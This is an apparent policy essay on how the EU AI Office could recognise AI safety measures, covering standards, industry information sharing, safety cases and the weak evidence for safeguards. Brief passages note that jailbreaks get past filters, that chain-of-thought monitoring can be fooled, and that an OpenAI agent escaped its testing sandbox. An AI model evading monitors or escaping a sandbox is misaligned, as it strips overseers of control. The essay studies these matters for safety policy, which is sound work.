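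It also held that the presumption of conformity did not bind the Irish court when deciding whether the stone was of acceptable quality under ordinary sales law. An AI provider that followed a listed standard might therefore satisfy the AI Office and still lose a lawsuit over harm its model caused.

The Commission also concludes from the ruling that it must monitor the drafting of standards in detail and check the final text. It has since written new guidance for its officials and moved the references to standards from the Official Journal's communications series to its legislation series.

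The second case concerned public access to these standards. In 2018, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four standards that supported EU rules on toy safety and chemicals. Verfassungsblog (2024) reports that the Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright, and that the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned it. According to IPPT's *CJEU, 5 March 2024* (2024), the court found that the standards were part of EU law, so the rule of law, transparency, openness and good governance created an overriding public interest in disclosure.

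The ruling concerned documents that people request from the Commission, and CEN-CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) stresses that it leaves copyright intact. Shops can still sell the standards. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, offers the first AI Act standard as a paid download. A researcher who doesn't want to pay should now be able to ask the Commission for a copy, but has to know that this is possible and wait for an answer.

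The Commission holds that the duty to disclose begins only when the reference to a standard appears in the Official Journal. It argues that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman pointed out in a letter of April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) that the Court has not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

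If a register entry pointed to a standard that people have to buy and created a presumption of conformity, the Court's reasoning would very probably apply to it, and the public could demand the standard's text. That would be awkward for an entry with security-sensitive details, since a provider could gain a legal advantage from a document that others weren't allowed to read. If the entry had no formal legal effect, the ruling probably wouldn't apply, and the AI Office could point to a paywalled text without having to give anyone a copy.

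The second arrangement may be lawful, but it would be a poor one. Researchers and civil society would learn very little about the state of the art from a title and a price. Providers would also treat an entry as an official expectation, whatever its legal status. The AI Office could avoid most of the problem by describing each method in its own words, in enough detail for a competent reader to judge it, because copyright protects the wording of a standard but not the method. Where the exact text matters, the Office could negotiate free reading access before it lists the standard.

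### More than three years for the first AI standard

The main objection to standards is that they take too long, and the AI Act is a fairly clear test of this. The Commission first requested standards in May 2023. Soon after the Act became law in 2024, the Commission's research centre, the JRC, reported that the work was slower than participants had expected. The experts had often struggled to agree even on which new documents to write and what each should cover.

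In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail and with how the standards fitted together. The work was due to finish in August 2025, but in April CEN-CENELEC told Euronews that it would extend into 2026.

That October the two organisations adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that the package also reduced the number of stages before publication, and that several members of the committee warned that it could undermine consensus. Their concern was reasonable, because the main reason to wait for a standard is that many different people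 have agreed to it. A standard that a small group finishes in a hurry loses part of its advantage over a list kept by officials.

The first standard, EN 18286, sets out requirements for a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and its reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. By early December it appeared to be the only standard listed for the AI Act. The process took three years and five months from request to publication, but the Commission's final assessment and publication accounted for only three months of that. Most of the rest was spent reaching agreement, which is a purpose of standards bodies.

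Meanwhile, the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems through the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The missing standards were a major argument for the delay, because companies would otherwise have had to comply without knowing the technical details. The duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk already apply, although no standard exists for them.

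Supporters of standards can fairly answer that the first standard is the hardest to write. JTC 21 had to agree on basic concepts that later work can reuse, and it was writing for products as different as medical software and exam-marking tools. A standard for the few companies that build frontier models could be narrower, but those companies would still have to agree with each other and the rest of the committee on questions that researchers have not settled.

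### Standards for general-purpose models

JTC 21 is not working on the duties that a register would help with. The Commission's request covers ten areas, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, all for high-risk AI systems. EN 18286 is primarily for organisations that sell such systems or put them into service, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A provider that fully followed EN 18286 would gain no presumption that it had properly evaluated a frontier model under Article 55.

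The Commission does not appear to have requested a standard for general-purpose models. If it did so now and the work went at the same pace, the first reference would reach the Official Journal in about May 2030. The Act contains a faster route, which lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called "common specifications", that also create a presumption of conformity. But the Commission must first have requested a standard and found that the standards bodies had refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to use this power even for the delayed high-risk standards, and that it might issue guidance instead.

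A standard could still be worth having for the parts of safety work that change slowly. EN 18286 is about how a company organises itself, and a good procedure for approving a release or recording an incident may stay good for a decade. The same is probably true of procedures for documenting an evaluation, choosing an independent tester or reporting uncertainty, so a committee could reasonably spend three years on them. The set of cyber tasks that can distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one changes every few months, and a register could list the current set while referring to the standard for the rest. Even the parts that change slowly would need review, because an open procedure can still produce serious mistakes, as it did when the US standards institute NIST issued a faulty cryptographic standard.

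California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies on standards without specifying which ones count. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A developer that fails to publish its framework or doesn't follow it risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

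SB 53's approach is quick, because the state does not have to wait for a committee or judge any evidence. It also makes companies' choices public, whereas the Code lets signatories share most of their reasons only with the AI Office. But SB 53 names no standard that a developer must use and no body to decide when the industry has reached a consensus. One company could adopt a demanding international standard, another could cite a practice that it and two competitors find convenient, and both would have described their approach. An entry in a European register would not fit the Californian wording very well either, because a foreign regulator's assessment of a test is not a national or international standard and need not reflect any consensus in the industry.

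## The case for industry exchange, open catalogues or no list of measures

A standard takes years partly because many people have to agree on it. The few companies that build frontier models could exchange information about safety measures much faster, and they already do so in two groups. Other approaches do without official recognition of measures. Researchers outside government publish open catalogues, and some policy proposals would have regulators judge a company's safety work as a whole instead of approving measures one by one.

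### Exchange among providers

According to the European Commission, the AI Office chairs the Signatory Taskforce, which is meant to ensure that the companies that signed the Code apply it consistently. The Commission publishes the taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members. Most signatories joined when the taskforce started in early 2026, and it must meet at least once a year (Werner, 2026, *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*). By 17 July it had already met four times.

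CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* summarises the July meeting. The Office explained how data on how people use a model after release can help a provider assess systemic risk. The group also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' safety frameworks, which allow a company to consider moving ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe one. The Office told signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

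That guidance is useful to a company taking part in the exchange, which received it long before anyone could have written it into a standard. The company can ask what counts as exceptional and object if the answer seems unreasonable. Everyone else has only a short summary that doesn't define "exceptional" or "appropriate".

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit with six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to its executive director, it has put more than $10 million into research on AI security and evaluations (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Meta belongs to the Forum but hasn't signed the Code. Mistral AI and xAI have signed at least the safety chapter but don't belong to the Forum. So neither the Forum's members nor the Code's signatories include every provider whose opinion counts towards best practice under the Code.

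Outsiders can read the Frontier Model Forum's technical reports. The Forum published four between April and August 2025, on capability assessments, risk thresholds, mitigations and third-party assessments. Its *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the uses and known limits of measures that members use or are researching, so a measure can appear in it before any company has adopted it.

The Forum's members also exchange more sensitive information in private, under an agreement that all of them had signed by March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (2025), the agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards); threats from people who try to steal or tamper with models; and worrying capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks.

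Suppose one company in an exchange of six finds a way of wording requests that gets dangerous answers past its filter. It can warn the other five the same day, so they can test their own filters before attackers find the same trick. A public register would be a bad place for this warning, because attackers would read it too.

Meserole told the US Congress in June 2026 that building on trusted relationships would be "faster and more effective than standing up new institutions from scratch". He was talking about security information, though, not about a list of recognised measures. A company can learn from a warning about a new attack that its filter has a hole, but a regulator can't use that warning to decide how good a filter has to be.

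The other argument is that companies speak more candidly in private. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for clearer legal protections so that companies have more reason to share. It also describes informal briefings to governments as valuable when both sides agree on what is worth discussing. A participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* suggests that a company's lawyers and press officers might let researchers share safety research with other companies when they wouldn't let them publish it. This is plausible, particularly for research that makes the company's own model look dangerous.

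Outsiders can't easily tell how well the arrangement works. The participant also notes that the full agreement isn't public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026) reports that members have shared jailbreak collections and improved safety protocols, and that this has helped them make their models safer. It gives no figures and no example of a safeguard that a company fixed because of a warning.

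The Forum has also begun to use the private channel for something closer to a register. The same update mentions "emerging practice" documents and evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts, which are questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to grow a particular virus. The Forum planned to say more about them later in 2026 and to try sharing information with other frontier companies. Some of its tools are too sensitive to publish, so the public would still see only part of what the companies had agreed.

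The main objection is that companies would be defining their own standard. If the Forum's members privately agreed on an undemanding test, they would have nearly established it as best practice under the Code. Their agreement might also count as an industry consensus under California's SB 53.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now want to set up a standards body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Reports have not explained how it would enforce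 these standards.

The companies took FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, as their model. But FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has to approve most of its rules. The AI companies wanted federal oversight at first, but went ahead without it after a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Their version would therefore lack the oversight that stops brokers from simply writing their own rules. Stan reports that Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, both criticised self-regulation by AI companies that month.

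The founders could also use the body against competitors. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of the plan, reports that the body would decide which models are advanced enough to need assessment. Meta and many developers of open models would probably escape the first round but could face assessment later, under standards they had little part in writing. The founders have discussed using independent researchers as scientific advisers, which would help if the advisers could publish their disagreements.

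None of this would bind the AI Office. It could treat the authority's standards as evidence of best practice and still demand more, but it would then need its own view of the state of the art.

### Open catalogues without official approval

Publishing a catalogue doesn't require a committee or a regulator. In 2024, six researchers at the AI Standards Lab published *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, a catalogue for people who write standards and codes. They put its text in the public domain, so the AI Office could copy any item into a register without permission, which it can't do with the text of a standard.

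According to *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative searched for documents that propose ways to reduce AI risks, extracted every item that met their definition of a mitigation and sorted the items into categories. Their *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* presents the result as a public database.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, identifies nine elements that recur in companies' safety policies and quotes the relevant passages side by side.

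| | *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* | MIT AI Risk Initiative | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 40 pages of risks and measures | 831 measures from 13 documents | 9 elements in 12 company policies |
| What each item records | Type, title and description; a label if the measure is experimental | The measure and its place among 4 categories and 23 subcategories | A definition, the companies that include the element, quotations, and related passages from the Code and SB 53 |
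| Evidence for an item | References to research, for some items | Somebody has proposed it | Companies have committed to it |
| Updating | A single paper from 2024 | Called "living", but with the same totals as in July 2025 | First version August 2024; revised December 2025 |

These projects show that small teams can list and sort a large number of measures from public documents alone. Being listed in one of these catalogues brings no legal advantage, so companies have little reason to lobby for it. The catalogues can also include unproven ideas, which an official body might hesitate to list.

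None of them settles which measures are good enough. The 2024 catalogue describes what each measure is but not whether or when to use it, in order to keep those two questions separate. It also argues that deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable takes moral as well as technical judgement, and that a company's engineers and managers shouldn't make that decision alone.

Inclusion in the MIT database is even weaker evidence of an item's quality. If a provider justified an evaluation to the AI Office by citing one of the database's 831 items, the Office would learn only that someone had recommended that evaluation.

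METR's counts are more informative, but they measure popularity. All 12 policies include safeguards for released models, while only seven include a commitment to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing, for example by giving it good tools and enough attempts. This second commitment may be among the most important, because a low score means little if the testers didn't try hard to get a high one, but a reader who sees the lower count might think it optional.

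The quotations that METR collects also show how much the companies' thresholds differ. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological risk covers help for people with a basic technical background, compared with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft's "Medium" level already covers some help for an expert with a doctorate. A test with students could therefore suit OpenAI's policy but not Microsoft's. METR sets the passages side by side and leaves readers to decide which company has set the right threshold.

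Keeping even a short comparison current takes work. METR's December 2025 summary covers 12 policies but still contains a sentence about "all three policies", apparently left over from an earlier version. The slip is harmless in a research report, but a similar mistake in an official register might lead a provider to use the wrong test.

### Judging the whole safety case

Some people would rather have no list of measures because they worry that a list rewards ticking boxes. A company could install each recognised safeguard, run each recognised test and stop looking for problems, even if the safeguards worked badly together or the greatest danger was one that no entry covered. A company with an unusual but better method would have to spend time explaining why the method wasn't on the list.

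The alternative is to make the company show that its model is safe enough, by whatever means it likes. In other industries the usual tool is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s. The requirement followed a fire on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people.

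A provider that wanted to release a model with expert knowledge of biology might start its safety case with the claim that the release would not noticeably raise the risk of a biological attack. It would then break this claim into steps that somebody can check:

1. The filter blocks almost all dangerous requests. The evidence is a report from specialists who spent several weeks trying to get past it.
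2. The few answers that get through don't help a novice much. The evidence is an uplift study with the filter switched on.
3. Nobody can get hold of the model without the filter. The evidence is the failure of a hired team to steal the weights.
4. The company would notice quickly if somebody found a new way past the filter. The evidence is a series of unannounced drills.

A reviewer looks for the weakest step. If the specialists wrote all their requests in English, the filter might be much worse in other languages, and the argument would then have to rely more on the second step. A list of separate measures is poorly suited to this kind of review, because an entry can record how well a filter did in a test but not whether it makes up for a weakness elsewhere in a particular company's defences.

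A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers and outside researchers have begun to explore documentation modelled on safety cases, and ways to estimate the remaining risk based on how well the safeguards work together. The Code takes a partly similar approach, since it requires companies to explain in each Model Report why they consider the risks acceptable.

But safety cases can also turn into box-ticking. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire in flight, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had become largely a paperwork exercise, because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. An AI company that wants to release a model next month has at least as strong a reason to start by assuming the model is safe. Safety cases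 therefore need reviewers who know enough to reject weak ones.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal AI law from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), has a detailed plan for such reviewers. The law would apply to frontier developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a safety framework covering five areas of risk: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and models that act outside human control. For each area, the framework would have to explain how the developer tests for the risk, why those tests are sufficient, which results would trigger new safeguards, and when the developer would tell the government.

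Federal examiners would then ask two separate questions:

- Does the developer do what its framework says? ARI calls this compliance assurance. Accredited private firms could eventually take over much of it, if enough good ones exist.
- Is the framework good enough? This is adequacy assurance, and the government would always do it itself.

SB 53 has no equivalent of adequacy assurance, so a developer in California could comply by following a poor plan perfectly.

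ARI would give companies less reason than EU standards do to aim only for formal compliance. Compliance would bring no immunity and no presumption in the developer's favour in a lawsuit, so a company could not rely solely on having adopted an approved measure. The minimum standards would also rise over time. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator could require equivalent protection from all developers in the next cycle. The regulator could relax a technical requirement if the science improved, but could never accept a lower margin of safety than before.

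One part of the plan might have the opposite effect. If the government and a developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, ARI would stop further development or release until they resolved the dispute. A delay of a few months can be very costly in this industry, so a cautious company would choose safeguards the regulator had already accepted, even if it knew of better ones, which is the behaviour critics expect from a list.

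The blueprint also involves something like a list, because the regulator would write minimum standards, drawing on companies' published commitments, independent research, its own technical analysis and the examiners' findings. Suppose one developer's framework relies on automated tests for biological risk and another's on a study with novices. The examiners would have to decide whether each is adequate, and their findings would inform the next set of standards. After a few cycles, those standards might contain much of what Eder and colleagues want in a register, with legal force.

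The best argument against judging only results is that reviewers need a shared reference point to interpret those results. An inspector can measure a factory's emissions, but nobody can wait to count the biological attacks that a model makes possible. Before release, the only results come from tests, and a reviewer has to know whether those tests were good. Without a shared reference point, two reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same evidence, and the company with the more persuasive writers would have an advantage.

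EU law also limits how far the AI Office could go in this direction. Article 55 sets a standard for the evaluation methods themselves, so the Office has to look at the method even if it is satisfied with the outcome. The Office also has few staff to spare for reading every argument from scratch. A register could speed this up by recording what each test can and can't show, as long as the provider still had to explain why the test suited its own model.

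## Is there enough evidence to recognise any measure?

A register can record how well a safety measure works only if someone has already established this. Eder and colleagues want the AI Office to check each measure for availability, proportionality and verifiability, which assumes there is enough evidence to do so. Critics can reply that the field is too young and that official recognition would give weak methods undeserved authority.

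Waiting for more evidence is also risky. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, harm may occur first.

### What tests have shown about safeguards

The experts reviewed 17 kinds of technical safeguard and found limitations in all of them. Five examples:

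| Safeguard | How it works | In its favour | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filters | Block dangerous requests and answers | Very effective against accidental harm and misuse | Need extra computing power; some attacks get past them |
| Adversarial training | Trains the model on attacks so that it learns to refuse | Makes misuse harder | Attackers keep finding new methods |
| Machine unlearning | Suppresses dangerous knowledge after the model has learned it | Can target one subject | Attackers can often bring the knowledge back; other abilities may suffer |
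| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Checks the reasoning a model writes down before it answers | Good at finding flaws in that reasoning | Can be unreliable, especially if training has rewarded harmless-looking reasoning |
| Sandboxing | Restricts what an AI agent can do outside a closed environment | Effective at limiting harm | Rules out some useful work |

The research behind these ratings was done before December 2025. The OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment later, so a register that listed sandboxing as effective would now need a note on how the agent got out.

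Most of the evidence comes from people who attack a safeguard and count how often they succeed. One public competition produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading companies' models. Developers also publish success rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. These rates fell between May 2024 and August 2025, but attackers with ten attempts still succeeded fairly often.

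These figures measure how well a safeguard holds up against a particular group of attackers, but not how much harm it prevents, because nobody knows how many real criminals gave up, or how many of those who got through could have used the answer. A test that finds no flaws is also weak evidence, because testers often miss them. Their success depends on who they are, how many attempts they get and which tools the model can use. A register entry should record these conditions along with the result.

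The experts recommend combining several safeguards, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. Suppose two filters each miss 10 percent of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, only 1 percent of attacks get past both. If both filters miss the same attacks, 10 percent still get through. A provider couldn't tell from separate entries for the two filters which rate to expect, so the register would also need results for common combinations.

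There is even less evidence on the safety frameworks that set out how a whole company manages risk. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes their effectiveness as uncertain. Most are recent, little information about them is public, and there are no standardised external audits.

### Missing consensus and poor implementation

A measure can also fail because companies apply it badly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the February 2026 review, separates this from a lack of scientific agreement. It sorts 39 open problems into three types:

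- Eight reflect a lack of scientific or technical consensus. Researchers don't yet know, for example, how to make unlearning last.
- Twelve are failures of implementation, where people broadly agree on what to do but don't do it well. Serious incident reporting is one of them, since only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response.
- Nineteen arise because AI practice doesn't fit established risk management. US aviation rules set a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. AI companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, so nobody can calculate whether a safeguard brings the risk below an agreed limit.

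The AI Office could act on the second type immediately, because specifying what an incident report must contain and who has to follow it up requires no new science. But an entry that recognised unlearning as a reliable safeguard would hide disagreement about its reliability. It would be better to label the method experimental and describe the test that could resolve the disagreement.

Seven of the 39 problems concern technical mitigations, which change the training data, the model or the software around it. The review attributes none of the seven mainly to poor implementation. The measures most people would expect to find in a register are therefore among the hardest to recognise with confidence. The counts are only a rough guide, though, because the list isn't exhaustive and a poorly understood area may have few problems that anyone can state clearly.

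The review calls the evidence on how well safety controls work "severely limited", because many controls are new and some have no sustained record of use. Eder, Oueslati and Ziosi helped write it and proposed the register two months later, so they knew the evidence was weak. Their procedure starts with a search for gaps, and a register might give companies and researchers a reason to fill them.

### What experts believed in 2024

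While the Code was being prepared, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked experts which measures they thought would work (*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, 2024).

Researchers drew candidate measures from the literature and settled on 27 after a workshop with AI safety specialists. They then invited 303 experts on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, of whom 76 took part. The participants rated on a five-point scale whether each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, serious threats to public safety such as biological weapons, and harmful discrimination. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

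Between 62 and 87 percent of the experts, depending on the risk, agreed that independent audits before deployment would be effective, and almost two-thirds included such audits in the ten measures they selected. For incident reporting and the sharing of security information, 70 to 91 percent agreed, and for risk assessments before deployment, 70 to 86 percent. At least 91 percent considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible.

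This was useful to people drafting a code in 2024 because it showed which ideas had broad support, but it is much weaker evidence that audits reduce risk. Uuk and colleagues asked participants to imagine that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out properly and that a capable regulator supervised them. The 87 percent were therefore endorsing audits done under those conditions. A real auditor may have only a few days and see only the model's answers, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites studies suggesting that such tests miss risks.

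The answers also don't show how large an effect each expert expected. An expert who expected audits to prevent a tenth of serious harm could tick the same box as one who expected them to prevent nearly all of it. The 76 opinions were not independent observations either. Many participants will have read the same papers, and the researchers had chosen the measures partly because experts had recommended them before. People from industry made up 17 percent of those invited but only 8 percent of those who answered, so the survey may have missed practical objections.

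Medicine has an example of experts agreeing on a harmful treatment. In the 1980s, many cardiologists gave drugs such as flecainide to patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because irregular beats were a warning sign of sudden death and the drugs suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo in about 1,500 patients. After an average of ten months, 63 of the patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of those on the placebo.

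The drugs improved patients' heart rhythm, and doctors wrongly inferred from this that the patients would live longer. A safety measure for AI could fail in the same way if it improved a model's score on a test but not its behaviour elsewhere.

### How consistently experts judge safety research

The AI Office and the Scientific Panel would still have to use judgement when assessing submissions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) provide some evidence on how far specialists' judgements agree. They had an AI model write 135 proposals for AI safety research and recruited ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to assess them. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could change their scores.

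Before the discussions, researchers who compared the same two proposals agreed on the better one only 53 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Discussion didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49 percent afterwards. But when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, others agreed with the choice 68 percent of the time.

The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. Baig and colleagues included a pair only if a researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer and estimated that other experts would match it 77 percent of the time. To make the estimate, they drew each proposal's score at random from two researchers who hadn't discussed it with the original researcher, and checked which proposal scored higher. Among the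 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 percent.

The 77 percent therefore applies to fairly clear cases, and experts agreed much less on a typical pair. The best AI model in the August study, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60 percent of the answers, and most of the others did about as well as chance. Some models' estimates changed by up to 25 percentage points when the researchers reversed the order of the two proposals.

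These researchers were judging plans for experiments. A submission to the register would include results, so assessors would probably agree more often than they did. The study still gives the Office good reason not to rely on one official's impression or let an AI model decide. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, so a company might get a better assessment from an AI model by repeating the wording of the Office's call for evidence.

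In the recorded discussions, one researcher had misread the proposal in 17 percent of disagreements. In another 6 percent both found it confusing, and in 9 percent one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A standard submission form and a literature search could prevent many of these disagreements. Another 21 percent came from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality, which published guidance could partly settle.

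The largest group, 23 percent, came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. More discussion is unlikely to resolve these disagreements. The Office could ask two assessors to score a submission separately, discuss it and record how confident they are. If they still expected different results, it could mark the question as open and say what experiment would answer it.

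### How medicine handles weak evidence

Medical guidelines often have to make recommendations before good evidence exists. Many use GRADE, a system that rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation.

Certainty has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies, in which researchers only watch what happens, usually starts at low. Reviewers then mark it down for any of five reasons:

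- The studies had flaws that could bias their results.
- Their results conflict.
- They tested different patients, treatments or outcomes from the ones that matter (indirectness).
- They included too few people to give a precise answer.
- Researchers or companies have probably left unfavourable results unpublished.

Reviewers can also raise their rating of the evidence, for instance if the effect is very large or increases with the dose. They rate each outcome separately, so a drug might have high-certainty evidence that it lowers blood pressure but only low-certainty evidence that it prevents deaths.

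The recommendation is either strong or conditional. Its strength depends on the certainty of the evidence, but also on the balance of benefits and harms, what patients value, and cost. If a patient taking the blood thinner warfarin has a bleed in the brain, a guideline can strongly recommend vitamin K to reverse the drug even if the evidence is of low certainty, because the bleed could kill the patient and the treatment carries much less risk. Conversely, excellent evidence for a small benefit may lead only to a conditional recommendation if many patients would rather avoid the side effects.

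The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service in England, uses GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence on treatments. It shows the strength of a recommendation through wording rather than the labels "strong" and "conditional", so "offer" a treatment is stronger than "consider" it. NICE can also recommend that doctors use a treatment only in research, and it explains the committee's reasons in the guideline.

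A register of AI safety measures could copy this grading system quite directly. Mougan and colleagues leave open how much information an evaluation must provide before a regulator can require it. With grades, the Office wouldn't need one minimum for every purpose. It could list a test with low-certainty evidence as something to consider, and reserve firmer wording for measures with better evidence or for risks so severe that waiting would be reckless.

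Even cardiology, one of the best-studied parts of medicine, has strong evidence for only a small share of its recommendations. Tricoci and colleagues examined American guidelines in 2009 and found that in the median guideline 11 percent of recommendations had the highest level of evidence, which means several randomised trials or a combined analysis of such trials. Fanaroff and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2019:

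| | American guidelines | European guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 2,930 | 3,399 |
| Highest level of evidence | 8.5% | 14.2% |
| Lowest level, such as expert opinion | 41.5% | 54.8% |

Only about a tenth of the recommendations in cardiology guidelines are supported by several trials. Cardiologists make the rest on weaker evidence, so the AI Office doesn't need conclusive evidence for every entry either. But the share of well-supported recommendations didn't rise in the ten years between the two studies, so listing a weakly supported safety measure probably won't by itself lead somebody to test it properly. The Office should therefore name the missing study and look for a way to fund it.

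The comparison with medicine has a limit. Heart attacks are common, so researchers can count them and learn within a few years whether a treatment works. AI-assisted biological attacks would be very rare, and a regulator can't run a trial to see whether a safeguard prevents them, so some AI measures will never have direct evidence that they prevent the outcome that matters most.

### Recognition for one purpose

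The grade gives the strength of the evidence, but a provider also needs to know which uses the evidence covers. The FDA has a procedure for this in drug development, separate from its recognition of standards for medical devices. It can "qualify" a tool, such as a blood test, a questionnaire or an animal model, for a stated context of use, which specifies the tool's purpose and the conditions for using it. The developer submits a letter of intent, then a plan, then the full evidence. Any drug company can then use the qualified tool in that context without proving again that it is suitable.

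In 2016 the FDA qualified a measurement of total kidney volume for trials in polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition in which cysts enlarge the kidneys. Patients with large kidneys for their age tend to lose kidney function sooner, so researchers can use the measurement to choose patients who are likely to get worse during the trial. They then need fewer patients or less time to see whether a drug helps.

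This qualification didn't cover using kidney volume to prove that a drug works. A drug might reduce the swelling without preserving kidney function, much as the heart drugs suppressed irregular beats without saving lives. Anyone who wanted to use kidney volume as proof would have needed separate evidence.

The same distinction would be useful for many tests of AI models. The register could recognise an automated test of biological knowledge as a way to rule out danger in a weak model, but not as proof that a stronger model would help a novice make a weapon.

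FDA qualification can take years, so the AI Office should copy the idea of a stated use but not the length of the procedure.

### A grade and a scope for training-data filtering

Training-data filtering shows how the two ideas would work together. The provider removes text on a dangerous subject before training so that the model doesn't learn about it. This is particularly attractive for models with downloadable weights, because users can switch off a separate content filter but can't easily add the missing knowledge. The provider also can't recall the weights if it discovers a problem later.

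In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of biology relevant to weapons, with no obvious loss of other abilities. The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore that knowledge well, through up to 10,000 steps of further training on relevant texts. But they could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt.

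The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filtering can be ten times as effective against this kind of tampering as defences that developers add after training. It also warns that filtering may leave a model without some useful abilities. Filters make mistakes, large datasets are expensive to check, and the text comes in many languages. Filtering also seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours such as toxic language.

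The grades below illustrate how an assessor could grade this evidence. They start at high because the experiments compared models that differed mainly in the filter, much as a randomised trial compares similar groups of patients.

| Outcome | Main reasons to mark the evidence down | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows less about dangerous biology | The models were far smaller than frontier models | Moderate |
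| Attackers find it harder to restore the knowledge by further training | The models were small, and real attackers may have more data, time and money | Low |
| Fewer people can make a biological weapon | The experiments tested models, not people, and a determined person could look elsewhere | Very low |

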